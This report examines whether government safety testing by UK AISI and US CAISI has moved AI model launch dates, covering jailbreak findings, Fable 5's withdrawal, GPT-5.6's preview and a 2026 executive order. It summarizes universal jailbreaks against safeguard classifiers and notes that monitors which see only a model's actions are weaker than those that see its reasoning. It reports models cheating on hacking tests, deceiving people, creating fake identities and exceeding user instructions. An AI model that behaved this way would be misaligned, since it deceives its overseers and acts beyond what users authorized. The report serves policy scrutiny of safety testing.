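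Anthropic described five kinds of attack on the classifiers protecting models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its repairs ranged from a patch for false claims of human review to a redesign of the whole safeguard architecture. Government testers had built a system that automatically turns a weak jailbreak into a stronger one, and it had recently produced an effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defences when it wrote its account, more than five weeks after Opus 4.1 was released.

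Anthropic gave no dates for the findings or repairs. The redesign was probably the repair most likely to delay a launch, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic did it before or after a release.

OpenAI was more precise about speed, reporting that it fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. ChatGPT Agent browses websites and operates a computer for the user. CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI's staff found that the two flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which takes control of an AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated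 the user on other websites.

CAISI probably found these flaws after the release, in which case they could not have affected the launch date. A one-day repair would rarely delay a launch anyway. The flaws were partly ordinary software bugs, which engineers can often fix permanently. Jailbreaks are harder to eliminate because an attacker can try variations of one that has been blocked.

UK AISI's work on biology began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. It responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. A few of the flaws were configuration gaps that let dangerous material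 in or out without triggering any check.

Testers found seven universal jailbreaks in four rounds of testing and patching before ChatGPT Agent launched. OpenAI patched all seven and wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would share the updated system with the testers for further testing. The testers had therefore not yet checked the latest version when the product launched.

OpenAI also explained why it would launch even though unknown universal jailbreaks might remain. It expected that they would be hard to find and that it might ban users who looked for them. It planned to reward researchers who reported new ones and to patch them quickly. It also judged that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months, giving the company time to notice.

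This reasoning makes late findings easy to accommodate. A company that already accepts the risk of unknown jailbreaks can patch a known one and conclude that its risk is the same as before the test. But if experts needed only a few hours to find that jailbreak, they are unlikely to need months to find another.

### The unverified repair to GPT-5.5

CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5 were mostly reassuring. Working with other parts of the US government, it tested whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical national security scenarios, and found no broad increase in dangerous ability over a helpful-only version of GPT-5. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's automated hacking tests, but specialists who tested its hacking ability by hand saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model.

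UK AISI's results were more worrying. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error were wide. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had never done. UK AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once inside. GPT-5.5 failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

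UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that drew out forbidden content on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with software tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but it acknowledged in the system card that UK AISI was "unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" because of a configuration problem in the version provided for retesting.

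OpenAI had other evidence that the repairs worked. The final launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that the company had verified from separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. But OpenAI did not say that this version blocked UK AISI's jailbreak. Blocking known attacks is also easier than stopping skilled people who can invent new ones.

In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Hashim accepted that the updated safeguards might well hold and that account monitoring and bans gave further protection, but objected that a private company was judging its own work on a matter of national security.

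With a correctly configured version and a few more days, UK AISI might have been able to check the repair, since the original jailbreak took only six hours to develop. OpenAI launched without that check, so it evidently did not treat UK AISI's approval as a condition of release. It isn't clear whether the configuration problem was found early enough for OpenAI to fix it before April 23.

### Jailbreaks in every round of GPT-5.6

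UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks also appeared not to weaken the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

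OpenAI most wanted to prevent these attacks. It is less concerned about a jailbreak that works on a single request, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the safeguards had a 5% chance of stopping an attacker at each of 100 exchanges, independently of the others, the attacker's chance of getting through all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak that works every time removes this protection.

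OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in OpenAI's first internal tests and on none after further fixes.

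The drop to zero shows that OpenAI can close a particular attack completely. It is weak evidence of protection against new attacks, which UK AISI kept finding after each round of improvements. OpenAI's monitoring system also had gaps, catching 80.6% of the dangerous hacking content in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

The company wrote that it had mitigated all the findings of four private red-teaming organizations before launch. It wrote only that it had worked on the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. The difference may just be careless drafting, but a reader can't be sure that all of those jailbreaks had been fixed by July 9.

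UK AISI had some advantages over a real attacker, so its finding jailbreaks "within hours" was less alarming than it sounds. Its staff could see inside the safeguards, while a criminal could not and might also lose several accounts in the attempt. It is unknown how long the same jailbreaks would have taken without these advantages.

UK AISI had other findings on GPT-5.6 that engineers cannot patch in a few days. In a simulated company network with antivirus software on every machine, the largest model reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for GPT-5.5. It tried to cheat in 12% of runs in the hacking tests, slightly less often than GPT-5.5, and on one impossible task it set off a security alert in the institute's own systems. UK AISI also found that monitors with access only to the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors with access to its reasoning.

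OpenAI published these results in the system card and released the model. The company had concluded that GPT-5.6 was below "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework, partly because in its own tests the model could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets unaided.

### Does this pattern show that testing works?

On a favourable view, tests are meant to make the product safer, so there is no reason to postpone a launch if engineers can repair a flaw in the time available. UK AISI believed that its work had substantially strengthened OpenAI's biology safeguards. By the end of the 2025 collaboration, its staff needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker.

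Defences also appear to be improving more broadly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the red team's work, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team took about 10 minutes to break the earlier one and more than seven hours to break the later one, a difference that UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts at 40-fold. The ratio somewhat overstates the change, because the team broke the earlier model with an already public attack. Davies credited the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

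A sceptic could say that the launch date is fixed and the company makes only the repairs it can finish in time. The red team had broken every model it tried, and Davies expected attackers to keep improving along with the defences. One model took about five hours to break on biology but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects, where the company had invested less. If companies release models regardless of what testers find, the findings can change only what the companies repair.

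The biology work of 2025 fits the favourable view fairly well. Because it was not tied to a single launch, the two sides could keep attacking and repairing the same safeguards for months, and the institute saw the safeguards get stronger. The hacking tests of 2026 fit that view less well. UK AISI could not check the repairs to GPT-5.5, and it could still break GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours after several rounds of repair.

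Even so, GPT-5.6's launch date was not clearly fixed. The US government had requested a limited preview, which gave OpenAI 13 more days for repairs before general release. OpenAI also gave its own reason for releasing the model in phases, which was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. During the preview, the commentator thezvi guessed that the model's layered safeguards were robust in practice for now.

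### What evidence would settle the question?

Companies could publish how long testers took to break each successive version. In a hypothetical example, an institute with the same staff and access each time needs 6, 15, 40 and then 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak over four rounds. The repairs would then be making the whole system harder to attack. If the institute instead needed 6, 5, 7 and 6 hours, the company would be fixing individual weaknesses while leaving others just as easy to find. Readers can't tell which of these happened from OpenAI's statement that UK AISI's jailbreaks were "often developed within hours".

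For each serious finding, a system card could also state when the testers reported it, when the company repaired it and when the testers confirmed the repair. A company could give an outside auditor its planned launch date before testing begins. Anyone could then check whether a serious finding had moved the date, or whether the company had launched before the testers confirmed the repair.

The most direct evidence would be a published threshold at which a finding stops a launch. OpenAI uses thresholds for some related decisions, including unpublished internal limits for biological risk. When outside biologists attacked ChatGPT Agent, 16 of their 179 submissions exceeded those limits. Before release, OpenAI either patched each one or decided on review that the content was allowed. There is no sign that this delayed the launch.

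OpenAI's published standard for jailbreaks is much looser. The company aims to make universal jailbreaks take an attacker "considerable time and effort", but gives no number. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That leaves room for expert judgement, which is reasonable when threats change quickly, but it means outsiders cannot tell how bad a finding would have to be before the group advised against a launch.

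A usable threshold might rule out general release if independent testers, with agreed access to the final safeguards, could find a universal jailbreak for long hacking tasks in less than a set number of expert hours. The number would be hard to choose. A ten-hour limit would have ruled out GPT-5.5 and every model for which Davies gave a time, while a one-hour limit would have allowed GPT-5.5's release despite a jailbreak that worked on every request OpenAI had supplied.

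Hours of effort are also a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged, because they depend on the testers' skill and on how much the testers can see. A company could pass more easily by hiding its monitor's reasoning from the institute, which would make the testing less useful for finding flaws. The rule would therefore have to set both the level of access and the number of hours, and someone would have to update them as attack methods improved. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an hour of a tester's time may now achieve more than it did in 2025.

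OpenAI has called on governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". A common threshold would reduce the commercial disadvantage of waiting, since rivals would face the same rule. A company can also publish its own limit without waiting for governments, and doing so before a test would make it harder to reinterpret an awkward result afterwards. It would still be unclear whether the company would delay a launch to keep to that limit until a finding crossed it shortly before the planned date.

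## Has government testing ever moved a launch date?

Government testing probably affected one launch date, the general release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, although that delay began with a White House request before testing was complete. UK AISI and its American counterpart are not publicly known to have delayed any launch from 2024 to May 2026. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and the US government forced it offline three days later over a flaw that Amazon researchers had found. The companies' own tests have changed launch plans more often than government tests have.

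| Case | What happened to the launch | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Institute tests, 2024 to May 2026 | No disclosed delay | None known |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Postponed | OpenAI wanted more safety tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limited group only | Anthropic's own decision |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Launched June 9, offline from June 12 to July 1 | Political decision after a private company's finding |
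| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Limited preview June 26, general release July 9 | Political decision, with government testing possibly affecting the length |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Slowed, then released from September 3 | OpenAI's own findings and a security incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | October launch cancelled | OpenAI's own findings |

The cause of a launch delay is easy to mistake, because officials can request or order one regardless of what the tests found, and testers often keep working during a delay that someone else started.

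### The record before June 2026

A delay caused by an institute would most likely be reported in a system card, an institute's report, a parliamentary answer or the press. The published accounts of tests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 mention no such delay. The best direct evidence against an earlier delay is Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which describes the June 2026 request about GPT-5.6 as the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch.

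That sentence covers only requests from the American government. A company might have voluntarily postponed a launch after reading a worrying result from US AISI or CAISI, and the British government might have asked for a delay privately.

No government test is publicly known to have moved a launch date, but some may have done so without being disclosed. Ministers would not confirm which models UK AISI had tested, and companies seldom publish planned launch dates. A company also has little commercial reason to announce that a government found a problem in its product.

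Suppose, for illustration, that each delay had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that none became public would be 0.8^3, or 51%, if there had been three delays, and 0.8^10, or about 11%, if there had been ten. On these assumptions, the absence of publicly known delays is fairly good evidence against frequent delays but poor evidence against one or two.

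If an institute had held up a major model for several weeks, somebody would also probably have told a journalist, though a delay of two or three days could easily have stayed private. The press learned of the plan to limit GPT-5.6 before the preview began, and of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation before OpenAI announced it.

An institute can also lengthen a schedule without moving a launch date. If a company knows from the start that testers want ten days with the finished safeguards, it can plan its launch ten days later than it otherwise would and still launch on time. Even the company's own staff might not think of that as a delay.

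Companies sometimes announce delays for safety reasons. On July 12, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned to launch an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) the following week, but needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported that this was the second postponement. Altman did not mention either institute. Companies have an unusually strong reason to be careful with open-weight releases, since they cannot recall the weights once people have copied them.

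### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model's ability to find security flaws made wider distribution too risky. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes the restriction as Anthropic's own and mentions no government request. The Axios report on GPT-5.6 is consistent with that account, since an American request to hold back Mythos Preview would have been an earlier case.

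UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos, but Anthropic had not announced a general release date that the results could have moved. Access grew through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defensive security work, and by early June about 200 firms could use the model, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. About two months after the first restricted release, Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards.

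Mythos Preview may have influenced government policy more than government testing influenced its release. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* suggests that concern about the model partly prompted President Trump's June 2 executive order.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government and UK AISI both tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch by attacking them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch by moving people from other teams. None of this is known to have changed the launch date.

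At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the government. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Under American export law, giving a foreigner in the country access to controlled technology can count as an export.

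Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export control authority of this kind. Gizmodo reported that some experts doubted its legal basis.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told officials about a way past the safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The test finding that led to the withdrawal came from a private company after the launch. Before the launch, UK AISI had reported progress towards a broader attack, but the model still went on sale.

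### Anthropic's objections and the government's reasons

Anthropic complied but disputed that Amazon's finding justified a recall. In its June 12 statement, it said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said that the flaws in a demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known.

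Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome, but Gizmodo reported that cybersecurity experts also considered the concerns overblown.

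Part of the dispute was about what counts as a failure. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin around the dangerous ones. Someone could therefore get past a classifier and reach only material inside that margin. Anthropic said Amazon had done this, and that the technique gave no access to the advanced hacking skills of Mythos 5.

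The government seems to have worried about what such a bypass might lead to. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's claim to have jailbroken the model's hacking abilities had alarmed the administration. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept ordinary users from those abilities. An official who saw one bypass three days after launch could reasonably have feared a worse one. UK AISI had made progress against the safeguards before the launch, which gave that fear some support.

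Anthropic's best counterargument was that every developer's safeguards had some narrow weakness, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

It also proposed a way to score jailbreaks so that companies and officials would react to them more consistently. The draft, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has four criteria:

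- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Based on Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. The government might have scored it higher, but it published no standard of its own for judging the case.

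Critics suspected that the action was motivated by Anthropic's months-long dispute with the Pentagon, and Gizmodo suggested it might have little or nothing to do with safety. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that explanation, since officials raised similar concerns about a company with no comparable public dispute. The dispute may still explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, but so may the fact that Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not.

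### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

If CAISI thought that highly of the old safeguards, it had little technical reason to support the order that took the model offline. That fits Transformer's report that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision. But the phrase is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and the company published it on the day it regained permission to sell the model.

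The government relented in stages. On June 26 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic's work had "yielded significant progress" and allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after it imposed them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

It is unclear how much of that time went into repair and how much into negotiation. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials during the talks. Wingrove and Metz reported that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic resolved their security concerns, but that it was unclear what that would require. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

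CAISI's tests may therefore have influenced when the model returned. They did not change the June 9 launch, and a political decision ended the model's first period on sale.

On June 30, Anthropic also promised chosen government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The partners could run their own tests before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff assigned to help them. The company also promised computing power for government testing and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a letter from Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases.

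Anthropic's published commitments set no minimum number of days for government testing. The company did not promise to wait for the results or to postpone a launch if they were bad. Expanded access could delay a future model if its schedule had no slack, but Anthropic could keep all of these promises and still launch on its chosen date.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration before Fable 5 went offline. Gizmodo, citing The Information, described weeks of talks about how OpenAI would release the model. In the week of June 22, the company told officials it planned a staggered release. Lutnick then spoke to Altman on June 24 and reportedly advised him not to start even a staggered release until other agencies had signed off.

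Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, formally asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners while the administration built its framework for testing new models. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. When they made the request, officials had some technical evidence from previews of the model's abilities, but CAISI had not finished testing it.

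OpenAI began the limited preview on Friday, June 26. About 20 organizations took part at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company proposed names and the government gave feedback on them. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

OpenAI agreed to this reluctantly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the preview a short-term step and said such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from customers and security defenders. In his memo, Altman told staff he hoped to release the model more widely a "couple of weeks later".

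CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9.

### How long was the delay?

The preview lasted 13 days, from June 26 to July 9. The government's involvement delayed general release by 13 days only if OpenAI would otherwise have made the model generally available on June 26. The date OpenAI would have chosen is unknown, and the length of the delay depends heavily on it.

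| Assumed general release without the government's involvement | Delay |
|---|---|
| June 19, a week before the preview | 20 days |
| June 26, the day the preview began | 13 days |
| July 3, after a one-week preview | 6 days |
| July 10, after two more weeks of red-teaming | None |

OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, which supports a date close to June 26. In *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, Holmberg (2026) also described the launch as postponed and said OpenAI had agreed to a White House request.

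But OpenAI might have waited anyway. It had its own reasons for a phased release, and Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers would attack the safeguards for two more weeks before launch. If OpenAI had planned that work regardless of the government's request, general release could hardly have come before about July 10. OpenAI may instead have added the testing because the preview gave it the time.

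The delay could also have been longer than 13 days. OpenAI and the administration had been talking for weeks, and the company may have given up an earlier date during those talks. The staggered plan it presented in June may itself have been a concession.

The request probably delayed the wider release by between a few days and two weeks. OpenAI complained publicly about the arrangement and expected to release the model more widely about two weeks later, so the request very likely had some effect. There is no good reason to treat 13 days as a precise measurement.

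### Did the government clear GPT-5.6 for release?

The White House disputed that it had given OpenAI a green light. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, the official also pointed out that the June 2 executive order bars mandatory licensing and said that any tests or meetings were voluntary.

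That is legally correct. OpenAI was under no export control order, and no published document required it to wait, but it had strong reasons to do so. Officials had forced its main rival to switch off two models two weeks earlier, and according to Axios's source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics told Fortune that a process with no published criteria and no appeal could let officials favour some companies over others. The White House denial does little to address that criticism, because a company cannot appeal if there is no formal decision against it.

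After the release, Altman was more positive about the process. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. He did not say what the changes were, whether CAISI's tests had led to them, or whether any had to be finished before July 9. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, but neither OpenAI nor the institute has said that those findings affected the launch date.

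The delay therefore began with a political decision. Officials acted because the model was so capable and their framework wasn't ready, and they could have made the same request even if CAISI had run no more tests. Testing probably had more influence on how long the preview lasted, since the reported green light came after CAISI's additional work. If CAISI had finished in three days, OpenAI might have released the model earlier, or the White House might have taken just as long to get its agencies to agree.

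GPT-5.6 is still the best candidate for a launch date that government testing helped to move. It is weaker evidence that a specific test result moved the date, because nobody has publicly identified a result that made OpenAI wait.

### OpenAI's decisions to slow and cancel launches

The next major delay came from OpenAI itself. On August 7, 2026, the company said that, based on internal tests, it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, its next model. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had suitable safeguards, as its safety framework required.

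A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of hacking risks.

A security incident also played a part. AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve security. It kept some larger training runs on hold for longer and restarted one of them on August 28.

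OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests the safeguards had improved, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the delay, because the two models differed in other ways.

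OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release began 27 days after the August announcement, but OpenAI had not published a planned date, so the length of this delay is also unknown.

The government may still have had indirect influence. After June, any American developer with a powerful hacking model had reason to expect questions from federal officials, and slowing down early was one way to avoid a public dispute. But OpenAI's framework called for stronger safeguards in any case, and no public account describes a government request.

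GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of test findings changing a launch. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them first.

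Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the problems had appeared in internal testing. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That probably made its tendency to exceed instructions more worrying, since fewer people would have been watching what it did.

UK AISI published a report on GPT-6 Astra the same day. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The report was about the version already on sale, and OpenAI attributed the cancellation to its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have seen the institute's results before they came out, but there is no evidence that they affected the decision.

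In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt, but doubted it was one, because many people who work on AI genuinely believe it is dangerous and investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about unsafe models. The decision also had a commercial cost, since it came the day before OpenAI's developer event and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI did not lose everything it had spent on the model, since it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base.

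Whether government testing affected later launches, such as those of Gemini 4, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, is unclear.

### Why companies' own tests move dates more often

OpenAI changed its launch plans for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and its open-weight model because of its own safety concerns. GPT-5.6 is the only model whose launch plan may have changed because of government testing. Some of this difference may come from what companies choose to publicise, since a company can present its own delay as responsible behaviour, while a delay caused by a government finding makes it look as if the company missed something.

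Internal testers can also start before outsiders get access, and they report to the people who decide whether to launch. A bad result from a government institute has to go through the same company process. If it causes a delay, the company may announce the delay as its own decision, and outsiders will credit the company's tests. The delays with a known cause therefore probably understate the influence of government findings, though it is impossible to tell by how much.

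Jackson accepted that OpenAI had probably made the right decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company should not make that decision. The leading developers have strong financial reasons to release the best model available, and a company that has fallen behind may be tempted to launch while a careful rival waits. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

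The withdrawal of Fable 5 complicates that argument. The US government overruled a company, but it acted on another company's report after the model was public, and CAISI apparently thought the existing safeguards were very strong. Even if officials had the power to stop a launch, they might not base the decision on their own testers' findings.

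## What does the 2026 US testing framework do to launch schedules?

The framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could delay the launch of a powerful American model by about a month or not at all, depending mainly on how early the developer gives the government access. Outsiders cannot tell which is more common, because the White House has kept the framework secret and neither the government nor any company has published how long a review under it takes.

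### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409 gave three departments 60 days to set up the framework: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They had to consult NIST and several White House officials. The order's text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI, the part of NIST that was already testing models before release.

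The departments had to develop classified tests for advanced hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was weak at hacking would not qualify.

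Under the voluntary part of the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government access to it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", which get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government has access to the model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to these partners. Because 30 days is the maximum, a three-day review would also comply. General release can come later by the length of the partner preview. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the 30 days as coming before public release, which doesn't match the order's wording.

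The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not rely on it in court to end a review that ran past 30 days.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to identify the risks. It also noted that the order provided no new money and left it unclear who would do some of the technical work.

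### How 90 days became 30

One draft of the order allowed a review of up to 90 days before launch, but some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Gold and Holmes attributed both figures to people who knew about the discussions, in *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I*. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but cancelled because he disliked parts of the text. He told reporters he did not want to do anything to "get in the way" of the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

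The version of the executive order that President Trump signed in June cut the maximum period to 30 days. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Going by the durations UK AISI has published, 14 days is enough for automated tests with quality checks and a report, and a thorough test needs about 30 days. With 90 days, testers could also run a study with human participants, or find a serious flaw and check the fix.

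### A worked schedule

Suppose a company gives the government access on day 0, the review takes the full 30 days, and the partner preview then lasts two weeks. Partners get the model on day 30, and the earliest general release is on day 44.

Whether this delays the launch depends on what else the company has to do in those 44 days. In the invented 60-day timeline used earlier, internal tests end on day 20, safeguards are ready on day 45 and general release comes on day 60. Suppose the company had already planned a two-week partner preview from day 46, alongside its final checks. If it gives the government access on day H, the earliest general release is day 60 or day H + 44, whichever is later. A full 30-day review therefore causes no delay if it starts by day 16.

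| Start of government access | General release with a 14-day review | With a 30-day review | With a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, during internal tests | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 114 |
| Day 20, after internal tests | Day 60 | Day 64 | Day 124 |
| Day 45, with finished safeguards | Day 73 | Day 89 | Day 149 |

Starting the review on day 10 doesn't delay the launch, but the government sees a model without its final safeguards. Waiting for the safeguards delays general release by 29 days. The 14-day review that the companies preferred would have reduced that delay to 13 days, while a full 90-day review would have delayed the launch in every row.

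The preview can also delay general release. If a company planned a general release on day 60 without a preview, a 30-day review of the finished safeguards would move it to day 75. If the government then wanted a two-week preview for trusted partners, the release would move to day 89.

Early access to an unfinished version would reduce the delay, and a company could also plan for the review from the start. The law firm Skadden's client advisory *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) recommended that developers consider whether to include up to 30 days of government access in their release timelines. If every covered model launched 29 days later, a company could still release models as often as before, but competitors outside the framework would gain about a month on each model.

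### What is known about the August framework

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went through the framework with a larger group, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who spoke to reporters about these meetings.

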